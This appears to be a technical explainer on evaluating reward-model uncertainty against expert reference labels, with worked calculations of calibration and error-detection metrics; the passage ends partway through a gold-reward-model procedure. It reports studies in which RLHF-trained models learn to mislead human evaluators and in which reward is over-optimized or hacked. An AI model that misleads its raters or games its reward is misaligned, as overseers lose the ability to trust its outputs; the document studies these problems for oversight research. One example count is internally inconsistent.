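# Testing Reward-Model Uncertainty Against Truth the Original Raters Lacked

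## Why held-out rater labels cannot settle the question

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good an AI output is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The model learns to give the picked answer the higher score. It then scores outputs in the rater's place, because people cannot read every output a language model produces during training. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

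Some reward models output an uncertainty estimate with each score. If these estimates are reliable, a developer can use them to decide which scores to act on and which to pass to a better judge. One way to test them is to hold some comparisons out of training and check whether uncertainty is high where the model picks the wrong answer. But the raters sometimes could not tell which answer was right, and on those comparisons their labels don't reliably show whether the model was wrong.

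### The model and its uncertainty

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y to a rival answer y′ is then

p = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose, whether or not the rater chose well. When the model gives an answer a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05 if the rater chose that answer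 and about 3 if the rater chose the other one.

Developers then use the finished reward model in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the language model's weights so that its outputs earn higher scores. In best-of-N sampling, the weights stay fixed, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of N answers from the language model. Both procedures favor outputs with high scores, including outputs that the reward model scored too high by mistake.

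*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) separates two reasons a reward model can be unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels. For example, if two summaries are about equally good, raters split evenly, and a thousand more raters would too. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, for instance when little of the training data resembles the prompt, and more or better data would reduce it.

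An uncertainty signal is any number meant to track how likely the model is to be wrong on an item. The simplest is the score margin, the gap between the two scores. A small margin puts p near 0.5, but it does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. The other common signal is the spread of predictions across an ensemble, which is several reward models trained with different random seeds or different samples of the data. Where the predictions diverge, the data did not determine the answer, so developers read the spread as epistemic uncertainty.

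A mistake that most raters share fits neither signal well. It is not random, and more labels from the same people will not remove it, though labels from better-informed people would. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, states the usual assumption that preferences come from one fixed reward function plus random noise in the choices. That assumption allows for inconsistent raters but not for raters who are all wrong in the same direction.

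Some training methods already depend on uncertainty tracking error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the spread of an ensemble with disagreement among annotators to adjust how much an agent relies on its reward. It assumes that a function of this uncertainty bounds the error in the reward, which rules out large errors where uncertainty is low. A test would have to establish that this assumption holds.

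### A mistake that the raters share

On HealthTap, an online service where physicians answer medical questions, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor answered no. The usual cause is a collapsed lung, and the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3, an early large language model, answered that the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) prints the two replies side by side. GPT-3's reply is smooth and suitably cautious, while the doctor's is clipped and abbreviated. A layperson who does not know that the surgery treats a different disease, also called emphysema, can judge the replies by little except their tone.

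Suppose seven in ten lay raters prefer the GPT-3 answer, which recommends the wrong treatment. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will score that answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In held-out labels from the same pool of raters, seven in ten again prefer the GPT-3 answer, so the model's choice counts as correct. Its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is also perfect, because it predicted 70% and 70% of the raters chose that answer.

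Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 70% more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that if a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose preference has shifted by δ, the average preference moves by f × δ, however many labels there are. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, a preference of 0.50 becomes 0.53 and the fitted score gap moves by about 0.12. Independent errors centred on zero would average out. The paper considers a shift caused by stressful working conditions, which it offers as a hypothesis without evidence that it occurs in preference data. The same arithmetic applies to a shift caused by ignorance.

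One study suggests that laypeople do make this sort of mistake. Shekar and colleagues had four physicians grade GPT-3's answers to 150 HealthTap questions, then asked 96 online participants whether a sample of GPT-3's and doctors' answers was valid, without telling them who wrote which. Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers; the last two figures did not differ significantly. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so physicians had doubted these answers but not always rejected them. The participants also judged answers one at a time, whereas raters for a reward model choose between two, and GPT-3 is long out of date.

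More recent evidence is limited and less consistent. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated medical answers from several current chatbots favourably, with little difference between models. They found the ChatGPT answers that physicians scored as more accurate harder to understand, but they placed more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians scored as more accurate. A sample of ten is too small to establish how often laypeople prefer less accurate answers, but the risk remains with models newer than GPT-3.

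### What each kind of label reveals

The rater label is the rater's choice, and the reference label is the better-informed judgment that the experimenter treats as truth and keeps out of training. A rater error is a comparison on which the two labels differ. The rater and the reward model can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table shows invented counts for a test of 1,000 comparisons in which raters err on 300.

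| Rater | Reward model | Comparisons | Verdict on the model by rater label | Verdict on the model by reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 630 | correct | correct |
| right | wrong | 70 | wrong | wrong |
| wrong | right | 60 | wrong | correct |
| wrong | wrong | 240 | correct | wrong |

Scoring the model against a rater's label gives the same result as scoring it against the truth when the rater was right, and the opposite result when the rater was wrong. In this example, the model matches the raters on 87% of 1,000 comparisons and the truth on 69%. Scoring against the raters therefore counts 130 of the model's answers as errors, although 60 of them are correct, and misses 240 of its 310 real errors.

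Testing uncertainty signals against held-out rater labels can lead a developer to choose the worse signal, which is more damaging than lost precision. Suppose one signal is high on exactly the 310 real errors and low everywhere else. Scored by rater labels, it finds only 70 of 130 supposed errors and raises 240 false alarms. Suppose a second signal is high on exactly the 130 comparisons where the model and raters disagree. It gets a perfect score by rater labels but catches only 70 of the 310 real errors.

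The more often the model copies raters' mistakes, the more its agreement with them overstates its accuracy. Let e be the share of comparisons that raters get wrong, and c the share of those mistakes that the model repeats. Agreement exceeds true accuracy by e(2c − 1). Here e is 0.3 and c is 0.8, so the gap is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. If c is below one half, agreement understates accuracy. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated classifiers scored against imperfect labels and found that the size and direction of the distortion likewise varied with the nature of the labels' errors.

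Models do sometimes copy the errors in their training labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports experiments in which a strong language model, trained on a weaker model's labels, often agreed with this supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. A strong model that made no mistakes would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, so any agreement beyond that must come from shared errors. In the invented example, agreement is 87% and the labels are 70% accurate, so at least 17% of comparisons must be shared errors (the actual figure is 24%). The paper also reports agreement separately for cases where the supervisor was right and cases where it was wrong, which is the table above in another form.

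In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average. As a simple stand-in for the students, the experimenters built a reward that checked only the two easiest tests. That reward correlated with the students' ratings at 0.59, almost as well as the students correlated with each other (0.63), while the full set of tests correlated with their ratings at only 0.49. Anyone choosing a reward by its agreement with the students would therefore have picked the two easiest tests over the full set. The experimenters wrote this reward by hand, so the result bears on rater agreement as a way to judge rewards and does not show what a trained reward model would have learned.

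### Four conditions for a valid test

A test of uncertainty against better truth has to meet four conditions:

1. The training labels come from raters who lacked the truth.
2. The reference labels come from an independent and better-informed source.
3. The sample contains enough rater errors.
4. The experimenters fix the uncertainty signal before they see the reference labels.

Raters who don't know the truth make different errors from raters who are careless. Lay raters who trust a confident tone err in the same direction on the same kinds of question. An experimenter could not reproduce this pattern by flipping a third of physicians' labels at random, because those errors would have no common direction and a reward model with enough data could average them away. Training on physicians' labels and testing on other physicians' labels also fails, because there is no gap in competence to study.

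Dentistry shows how a reference that is not independent can inflate a system's score. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, the label was either a person's reading of the same image the system received or something whose origin the reviewers could not establish. One commercial platform found 92.3% of lesions when the reference was a consensus of readers of the same image, but 47.9% when it was three-dimensional scans (cone-beam computed tomography) read blind. Alkhattab and Bokhary offer the pair as an illustration, and differences between the patients may account for part of the gap. However, an ordinary dental X-ray hides many lesions, and when readers miss them, a system that also misses them is scored as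 correct.

New labels must come from different people whose errors are independent of the original raters' errors. A second panel of laypeople would have the same blind spot as the first. A physician is better informed but may lean toward the lay verdict after seeing it. Knowing where an answer came from can also bias physicians. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI system rated those lower than the doctors' answers, while a blinded group showed no significant difference. Better sources also make errors. The three-dimensional scans found 89% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed, compared with 27% for a single digital X-ray, and Foody cites medical research in which expert labelers disagreed on up to 25% of cases. Physicians' labels can be used to test lay raters only if the physicians' error rate is well below the laypeople's.

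The need for enough rater errors is easy to underestimate. Suppose raters get only 30 of 1,000 comparisons wrong, and the model copies 24 of those mistakes and makes 97 of its own on the other 970. An uncertainty signal that flags all 97 and none of the 24 would catch 80% of the model's errors and earn a good overall score, despite having no ability to detect the mistakes the raters passed on.

Raters make many errors when they judge hard tasks under time pressure. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong on 31% to 43% of items, depending on the task and set-up. After RLHF had trained the language model for approval, they were wrong on 46% to 59%. A sample from an optimized model therefore contains more rater errors than one from its predecessor, and is closer to what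 the reward model will score in use. Even so, a sample can easily contain too few errors for a precise measurement. If raters judge 250 programs with a 31% error rate, they misjudge about 78, and a detection rate near one half measured on those 78 has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. With a 3% error rate, they would misjudge seven or eight.

Medicine also has a precedent for fixing the signal in advance. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* quotes two questions from QUADAS-2, a checklist for judging studies of diagnostic tests. One is whether investigators interpreted the test without knowing the reference result, and the other is whether they set any threshold beforehand. A threshold computed from the collected data does not count. Reward models involve many such choices, including the number of ensemble members, the signal itself, and how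 wide an interval around each score must be before two scores count as overlapping. Someone who tries twenty versions against the physicians' labels and reports the best has in effect trained on those labels. *RewardUQ* avoids this by tuning each method on one preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and reporting results on another, RewardBench.

### Three claims that a study might make

"The uncertainty predicts error" can mean three things, and each requires different evidence. The weakest is that uncertainty predicts where the reward model disagrees with the raters. Held-out rater labels are the right test for this, and they are enough for a developer who only wants to know where another label from the same pool would be informative.

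Gleave and Irving trained reward-model ensembles on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and found the combined predictions well calibrated against human choices. To isolate epistemic uncertainty, they trained an oracle on the full set of human labels, used it to label the data for new ensembles, and measured how far each ensemble's predictions departed from the oracle's. The correlation between that departure and the ensemble's disagreement was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. That is a poor result for the easiest of the claims, and it doesn't show whether the raters were right, because the oracle learned from their labels. If people liked a summary for its fluency even though it misstated the post, it would still count as the better one.

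A stronger claim is that uncertainty predicts error within human competence, on comparisons the raters got right. The table has 700 of these, and the signal has to separate the model's 70 errors from its 630 correct judgments. Such errors come from sparse data or unfamiliar prompts, and ensemble disagreement was designed to detect them. The experimenter still needs reference labels, at least to identify these 700 comparisons. *RewardUQ* reports how often a model is confident and false, but it counts a judgment as false when it contradicts the preference recorded in the evaluation dataset. Without knowing which comparisons the original raters could judge, a reader cannot tell whether a low rate of confident falsehood reflects skill within the raters' competence or outside it.

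The most important claim for safety is that uncertainty predicts the model's errors on questions beyond the raters' competence. To support this claim, uncertainty must be higher on the 240 comparisons where the model repeated the raters' mistake than on those where the model was right. These 240 errors and the other 70 need separate results, because a pooled score over all 310 can hide failure on the 240 behind success on the 70.

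It is unclear whether any uncertainty signal could pass this test. A reward model that learned everything it knows about medicine from lay preferences would have no way to detect the mistakes the raters share. But reward models usually start from language models already trained on a great deal of text, including medical text, and what they learned from it may conflict with the labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives some reason for hope. When the training loss encouraged confident predictions even against the supervisor, students in a handful of settings matched the truth more often than they matched the supervisor. These accuracy figures don't show whether an uncertainty signal can detect such a conflict when the model still agrees with the raters.

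If a reward model trained on laypeople's ratings passes a test against physicians' judgments, the result can show that its uncertainty is informative on questions beyond lay competence. Extending that result to questions that physicians cannot answer either is an argument by analogy. Its strength depends on how closely the gap between laypeople and physicians resembles the gap between physicians and the truth.

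## Measuring whether uncertainty tracks error

An experimenter who has both rater labels and reference labels for the same comparisons can measure how well the uncertainty signal identifies the model's errors. Researchers use at least half a dozen measures for this. These assess different things, so a signal can do well on one and fail another.

One hypothetical test can illustrate all the measures in this section. A reward model trained on laypeople's preferences judges 1,000 pairs of medical answers, and physicians supply the reference labels. The uncertainty signal has two levels, confident for 600 pairs and unconfident for 400.

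| Rater | Reward model | Confident pairs | Unconfident pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 420 | 200 |
| right | wrong | 30 | 100 |
| wrong | right | 30 | 60 |
| wrong | wrong | 120 | 40 |

By rater label, the model is wrong in the second and third rows, which contain 60 confident pairs and 160 unconfident ones, so its accuracy is 78%. By reference label, it is wrong in the second and fourth rows, which contain 150 confident pairs and 140 unconfident ones, so its accuracy is 71%. Some measures also need probabilities, so suppose the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.90 on every confident pair and 0.60 on every unconfident one.

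### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether a model that states 80% is right 80% of the time. The experimenter sorts the judgments into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of correct judgments, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

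The example has two bins. By rater label, 540 of the 600 confident choices (90%) and 240 of the 400 unconfident ones (60%) are correct. Both shares match the stated probabilities, so ECE is zero. By reference label, the shares are 75% and 65%, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Several choices in the calculation can distort the result. Preference datasets often list the preferred answer first, and if the experimenter bins the probability that the first answer wins, every bin will show a frequency of 100%. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting each pair twice, once in each order. The number of bins also affects ECE. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared confidence signals on 842 questions, and one signal's ECE was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. *Calibration through the Lens of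 Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that, without wide bins, a trivial change in the predictions can make ECE jump. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two events and one of them happens, its ECE is zero. If it instead assigns 0.501 to the event that happens and 0.499 to the other, and each probability has its own bin, its ECE is 0.499.

More fundamentally, ECE does not measure whether the model's probabilities distinguish its errors from its correct judgments. If the model in the example assigned 0.71 to every pair instead of using two different probabilities, its ECE would fall from 0.11 to zero, because it is right on 71% of pairs by reference label. But identical probabilities would not help a developer find the 290 errors.

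Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, confirmed in a simulation that good calibration doesn't guarantee that uncertainty tracks error. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty and generated right and wrong answers accordingly. A method that always stated the average accuracy had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.00 but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

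A confidence signal can have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than another and still be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg compared the confidence that small language models expressed in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Verbal confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068 with ten bins, but it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. Agreement scored about twice as high on the component that reflects how well a signal separates right from wrong answers.

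*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite fault in language models whose confidence separated correct from incorrect answers well but had a high ECE. This fault is easier to repair because a developer can adjust calibration without changing the ranking. For example, halving every score gap in a reward model moves all its probabilities toward 0.5 but keeps them in the same order. For the same reason, recalibration can't fix a poor ranking. If the developer changed 0.90 and 0.60 in the example to 0.75 and 0.65, ECE by reference label would be zero, but the same 150 errors would remain among the confident pairs.

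The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p that a choice is correct and the outcome z, which is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an error:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − z_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. A confident choice scores (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. An unconfident choice scores 0.16 if correct and 0.36 if wrong. The average score is (540 × 0.01 + 60 × 0.81 + 240 × 0.16 + 160 × 0.36) / 1,000 = 0.150 using the rater labels and 0.218 using the reference labels.

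The Brier score is hard to interpret on its own. In 1973, Murphy published a decomposition for weather forecasts that expresses the score as a calibration penalty minus resolution plus a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between stated probability and accuracy. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and a. In the example, resolution is 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18² = 0.0216 by rater label and 0.6 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.06² = 0.0024 by reference label, a ninth as much.

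Scored against the reference labels, the model that always outputs 0.71 has a Brier score of 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.206, which is better than the original model's 0.218. The original model scores worse despite being slightly able to find errors, which the constant model cannot do, because its calibration penalty of 0.0145 is larger than its resolution of 0.0024. An experimenter who uses the Brier score to choose an uncertainty signal should report calibration and resolution as well as the total.

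### AUROC for detecting errors

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well uncertainty ranks errors above correct judgments. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct judgment, with ties counted as half. A perfect signal scores 1, and a signal no better than chance scores 0.5.

According to the rater labels, the model makes 220 errors and 780 correct judgments, which gives 171,600 pairs of one error and one correct judgment. In 86,400 of these pairs (160 × 540), the error is unconfident and the correct judgment is confident, so the signal ranks the pair correctly. In another 70,800 (160 × 240 + 60 × 540), the two tie. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (86,400 + 35,400) / 171,600 = 0.71.

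The reference labels give 290 × 710 = 205,900 pairings. The signal ranks 140 × 450 = 63,000 of them correctly and ties on 140 × 260 + 150 × 450 = 103,900. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (63,000 + 51,950) / 205,900 = 0.56. The signal is only a little better than chance, although it had looked moderately useful.

AUROC does not depend on how many errors the model makes. For a two-level signal it reduces to

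AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of correct judgments that are confident − share of errors that are confident).

*RewardUQ* illustrates the consequence with two models. The first makes 100 correct judgments, 40 of them confident, and 10 errors, 2 of them confident. The second has the same totals but is confident on 70 correct judgments and 5 errors. For both models, the share of correct judgments made confidently is 0.2 higher than the share of errors made confidently. Both therefore have an AUROC of 0.60, although the second makes more than twice as many confident errors.

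When errors are rare, a signal with a high AUROC can also produce many false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 judgments are wrong and a signal flags 80% of the errors and 20% of the correct judgments. Its AUROC is 0.80, but only 24 of the 218 judgments it flags are errors. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) prefers the area under the precision-recall curve for unbalanced data like these. Precision is the share of flagged judgments that are errors (11% here), and recall is the share of errors that the signal flags.

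A signal can have a high AUROC just by identifying hard questions. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, a method that used each question's true difficulty and ignored the answer reached 0.83. Such a signal is enough to decide which questions to send to an expert, but it wouldn't help with best-of-N sampling, where the developer needs to know which of several answers to the same question the reward model has overrated.

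### Risk and coverage

A developer can discard judgments whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of judgments kept, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, if uncertainty tracks error, also reduces selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

Keeping only the confident pairs in the example gives up 400 judgments, for a coverage of 60%. The error rate falls from 22% to 10% (60/600) by rater label, but from 29% to 25% (150/600) by reference label, an improvement of four percentage points.

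The usual summary is the area under this curve (AURC), the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. With ties broken at random, it is 0.13 by rater label and 0.26 by reference label, while an uninformative signal would give 0.22 and 0.29. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites AURC as a weighted error rate in which more confident errors count more. An error at the edge of the most confident 1% has a weight of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, compared with ln(1/0.5), or 0.7, for one in the middle of the ranking. The weight has no upper limit as confidence rises.

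Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a case in which this weighting changed which of two image classifiers scored better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one classifier was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but the other got the better AURC because of a few highly confident errors by the first. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. In a test of reward models, a physician's mistake on a pair where the model is very confident would distort AURC in the same way.

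Their alternative counts kept errors as a share of all judgments instead of kept judgments only. They call this the generalized risk and the area under its curve AUGRC. An error's weight then falls in a straight line from 1 at the top of the ranking to 0 at the bottom. AUGRC also follows directly from accuracy a and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The AUGRC is 0.074 by rater label (0.290 × 0.172 + ½ × 0.22²) and 0.133 by reference label (0.442 × 0.206 + ½ × 0.29²). An uninformative signal would get 0.145 by reference label, which is half the error rate. On five of six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which of 13 methods ranked in the top three.

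Someone concerned with safety may reasonably want confident errors to count for more than they do in AUGRC. The experimenter should then base the extra weight on the harm such errors do, rather than use AURC's logarithmic weighting, which is unrelated to harm.

### RewardUQ's rates and ranking score

*RewardUQ* assigns each answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which give an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant the experimenter sets. A judgment between two answers is confident if their intervals don't overlap. Combining confidence with correctness gives four rates, each a share of the whole test set: confident true (CT), confident false (CF), unconfident true and unconfident false.

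In the example, switching from rater labels to reference labels lowers the CT rate from 54% to 45% and raises the CF rate from 6% to 15%. The CF rate is the share of comparisons on which a confident error would pass unnoticed, and it equals the generalized risk at 60% coverage. It is the most direct measure of danger in the set, but it is easy to manipulate. Raising β widens every interval until they all overlap and both rates drop to zero, so the two rates are informative only together.

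The ranking score RS merges them. With T correct judgments and F errors in total, and CT and CF now standing for counts,

RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

At α = 0 the score is the difference in shares from the AUROC formula above, so for a two-level signal AUROC is (1 + RS) / 2. At α = 1 it is the CT rate minus the CF rate, and accuracy affects the score much more. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise and does not derive the value from how harmful errors would be in any application.

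RS computed from the rater labels is 540 / (780 + 44) − 60 / (220 + 156) = 0.655 − 0.160 = 0.50. RS computed from the reference labels is 450 / (710 + 58) − 150 / (290 + 142) = 0.586 − 0.347 = 0.24.

If the model were confident on every pair, its RS by reference label would be 710/768 − 290/432 = 0.25. Its actual score is 0.24, so the uncertainty signal lowers it slightly. By rater label, the always-confident model gets 0.36, and the signal appears to add 0.13. Any report of RS needs the always-confident baseline, because RS rewards accuracy as well as good use of uncertainty and can be positive even when the signal doesn't help.

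### Error size and soft reference labels

The measures so far treat each judgment as right or wrong. Spearman correlation can also use the size of the error. The experimenter ranks the comparisons by uncertainty, ranks them again by error size, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that larger errors always come with higher uncertainty.

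If the labels are binary, however, error size has only two values, and the example becomes a two-by-two table. The correlation is (160 × 540 − 240 × 60) / √(220 × 780 × 400 × 600) = 0.35 with the rater labels and 0.11 with the reference labels. Even if all 290 errors by reference label were among the 400 unconfident pairs, the correlation would be below 1, because the other 110 unconfident pairs would not be errors.

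A soft reference label gives the share of experts who prefer an answer, or a well-informed estimate of that share. Gleave and Irving had such labels from their oracle, and they measured error size by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probability and the oracle's. If q is the reference probability for the model's chosen answer and p is the model's own, one form of this divergence is

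KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

It is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose ten physicians judge each of three pairs:

| Model's probability for its choice | Physicians who agree | Verdict by majority | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 of 10 | wrong | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 6 of 10 | right | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0 of 10 | wrong | 2.30 |

Under a binary label, the first and third pairs are equal errors, although the divergence on the third is 28 times as large. The second pair is correct, although the model is much further from the physicians on that pair than on the first.

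Soft labels also correct a distortion caused by ties. When two answers are equally good, one physician's choice between them is close to random, so the model will be "wrong" about half the time whatever it predicts. A small score margin predicts these errors well, so detecting ties raises its AUROC. With a soft label of 0.5, a model that predicts 0.5 has made no error, and detecting the tie no longer improves the result. The remaining error is closer to what epistemic uncertainty is supposed to track.

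Physician panels are expensive, though. The vote share from ten physicians has a standard error of up to 0.16, so the second row of the table could easily have come out as an even split. The share also measures how many physicians prefer an answer, not how harmful the other answer is. All ten may prefer one answer because it is slightly clearer or because the other would kill the patient, and the vote share would be the same in both cases.

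Ratings on a scale can capture severity. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested reward models on datasets that rate answers for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm. They reported the mean squared error on the half of the items with the lowest uncertainty, which is one point on a risk-coverage curve with squared error as the loss. They measured error against the datasets' own ratings, so the results don't show competence beyond that of the raters.

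They also reported R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, which sometimes ranked methods differently from squared error. On the severity data, a deep ensemble had a higher R² than a dropout method (0.88 against 0.86) but also a larger squared error (0.110 against 0.073). Each method keeps its own half of the items, and the reported figures imply that the ensemble's half had more widely spread ratings, which raises R² for the same error. Squared error is safer for comparing methods, though it also depends on which items each method keeps.

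### Which measure suits which use

When a reward model can abstain, the relevant metric is selective risk, the error rate among the judgments it keeps, measured at the coverage the developer plans to use, because users will receive only those judgments. AUGRC is better for comparing uncertainty signals before the developer has chosen a threshold.

A developer who sends items to a better judge wants to catch as many errors as the budget allows. If physicians review the 400 unconfident pairs, they will see 140 of the model's 290 errors. A random 400 would contain 116, so using the signal catches 24 more. The rater labels would have made this gain look like 72 errors (160 against 88). The right measures are precision and recall at the planned budget, together with the CF rate, which covers the errors that nobody reviews.

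All of these measures are harder to apply when uncertainty is used to choose which items to label. The uncertainty estimate should track epistemic uncertainty, so the most suitable measure is Spearman correlation with error against soft labels, but the real test is whether the chosen labels improve the model. Gleave and Irving used several selection methods to choose 4,096 comparisons each. Neither choosing small margins nor choosing large ensemble spread did significantly better than choosing at random, even though the model was well calibrated.

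The size of a reward penalty depends on the size of the uncertainty, u. A common scheme subtracts a multiple of u from the score r, so doubling every u doubles the penalty but leaves AUROC unchanged. Adding a constant to every u doesn't change which answer to a prompt wins. *RewardUQ* offers one check, the expected bound calibration error, which measures how far observed frequencies fall outside the bounds that the intervals imply. Very wide intervals satisfy it trivially, so it needs to be paired with a ranking measure. None of these measures accounts for the direction of the error, although a penalty helps when a score is too high and does further damage when it is already too low. An experimenter with graded reference labels can put r and the reference scores on one scale, then correlate u with r minus the reference score.

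Some other uses require calibrated probabilities. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) studies process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. Picking the best of several solutions requires only ranking them, but deciding how many to generate requires the probability p that one attempt succeeds, because the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For at least a 95% chance, five attempts are enough if p is 0.5, but 14 are necessary if p is 0.2, so a model that overestimates p would lead to too few attempts.

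### Reporting results twice

An experimenter should compute every measure twice, once against rater labels and once against reference labels, using the same comparisons and thresholds. The gap between the two results shows how much of the apparent performance comes from predicting the raters. Computing the measures again for the same choices, but with every confidence set to the same value, shows what the uncertainty signal contributes.

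| Measure | By rater label | By reference label | By reference label, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 71% | 71% |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.218 | 0.206 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Selective risk at 60% coverage | 10% | 25% | 29% |
| AURC | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| AUGRC | 0.074 | 0.133 | 0.145 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.35 | 0.11 | undefined |
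| Confident-false rate | 6% | 15% | 29% |
| RS (α = 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The last two entries in the final column treat every pair as confident. Reference labels contain errors too, so the middle column is only an estimate of the truth.

Even the reference column combines two kinds of error. The rater was right on 130 of the model's 290 errors, and the model is confident on 30 of these (23%). On the other 160, the model repeated the rater's mistake, and it is confident on 120 (75%). It is confident on 63% of its 710 correct judgments. Measured against those correct judgments, the signal detects the model's own mistakes fairly well, with an AUROC of ½ + ½ × (0.63 − 0.23) = 0.70. It is worse than chance on the mistakes the model learned from the raters, with an AUROC of ½ + ½ × (0.63 − 0.75) = 0.44. The overall AUROC of 0.56 is the average of the two, weighted by the number of errors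 in each group.

The experimenter should also compute the measures on the 250 rater errors alone. On each of these pairs, the model is right by one label and wrong by the other, so AUROC by reference label must equal 1 minus AUROC by rater label. In the example, AUROC is 0.29 by reference label and 0.71 by rater label. The better a signal predicts disagreement with the raters on these pairs, the less well it predicts real mistakes.

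## Using a synthetic gold reward model as the truth

Physicians' judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and the measures in the previous section need hundreds or thousands of them. Another reward model is a cheaper source of reference labels. The experimenter treats the scores of a large reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth and trains smaller reward models, called proxies, on labels it supplies. Because the gold model can score any text, the experimenter can measure how far a proxy's score is from the gold score on every output, and check whether the proxy's uncertainty is high where the distance is large.

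The set-up comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how a language model can keep gaining reward while its outputs get worse. The paper used this set-up because human labels would have cost too much. It did not measure uncertainty, but testing uncertainty this way takes only two more steps.

### The procedure

1. Choose a gold model. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.
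2. Have a language model answer each prompt twice, and label each pair with the gold model. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for validation.
3. Train the proxies on these labels. Theirs ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They dropped two smaller ones that did little better than chance, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size stayed close to chance.
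4. Put the gold and proxy scores on one scale.
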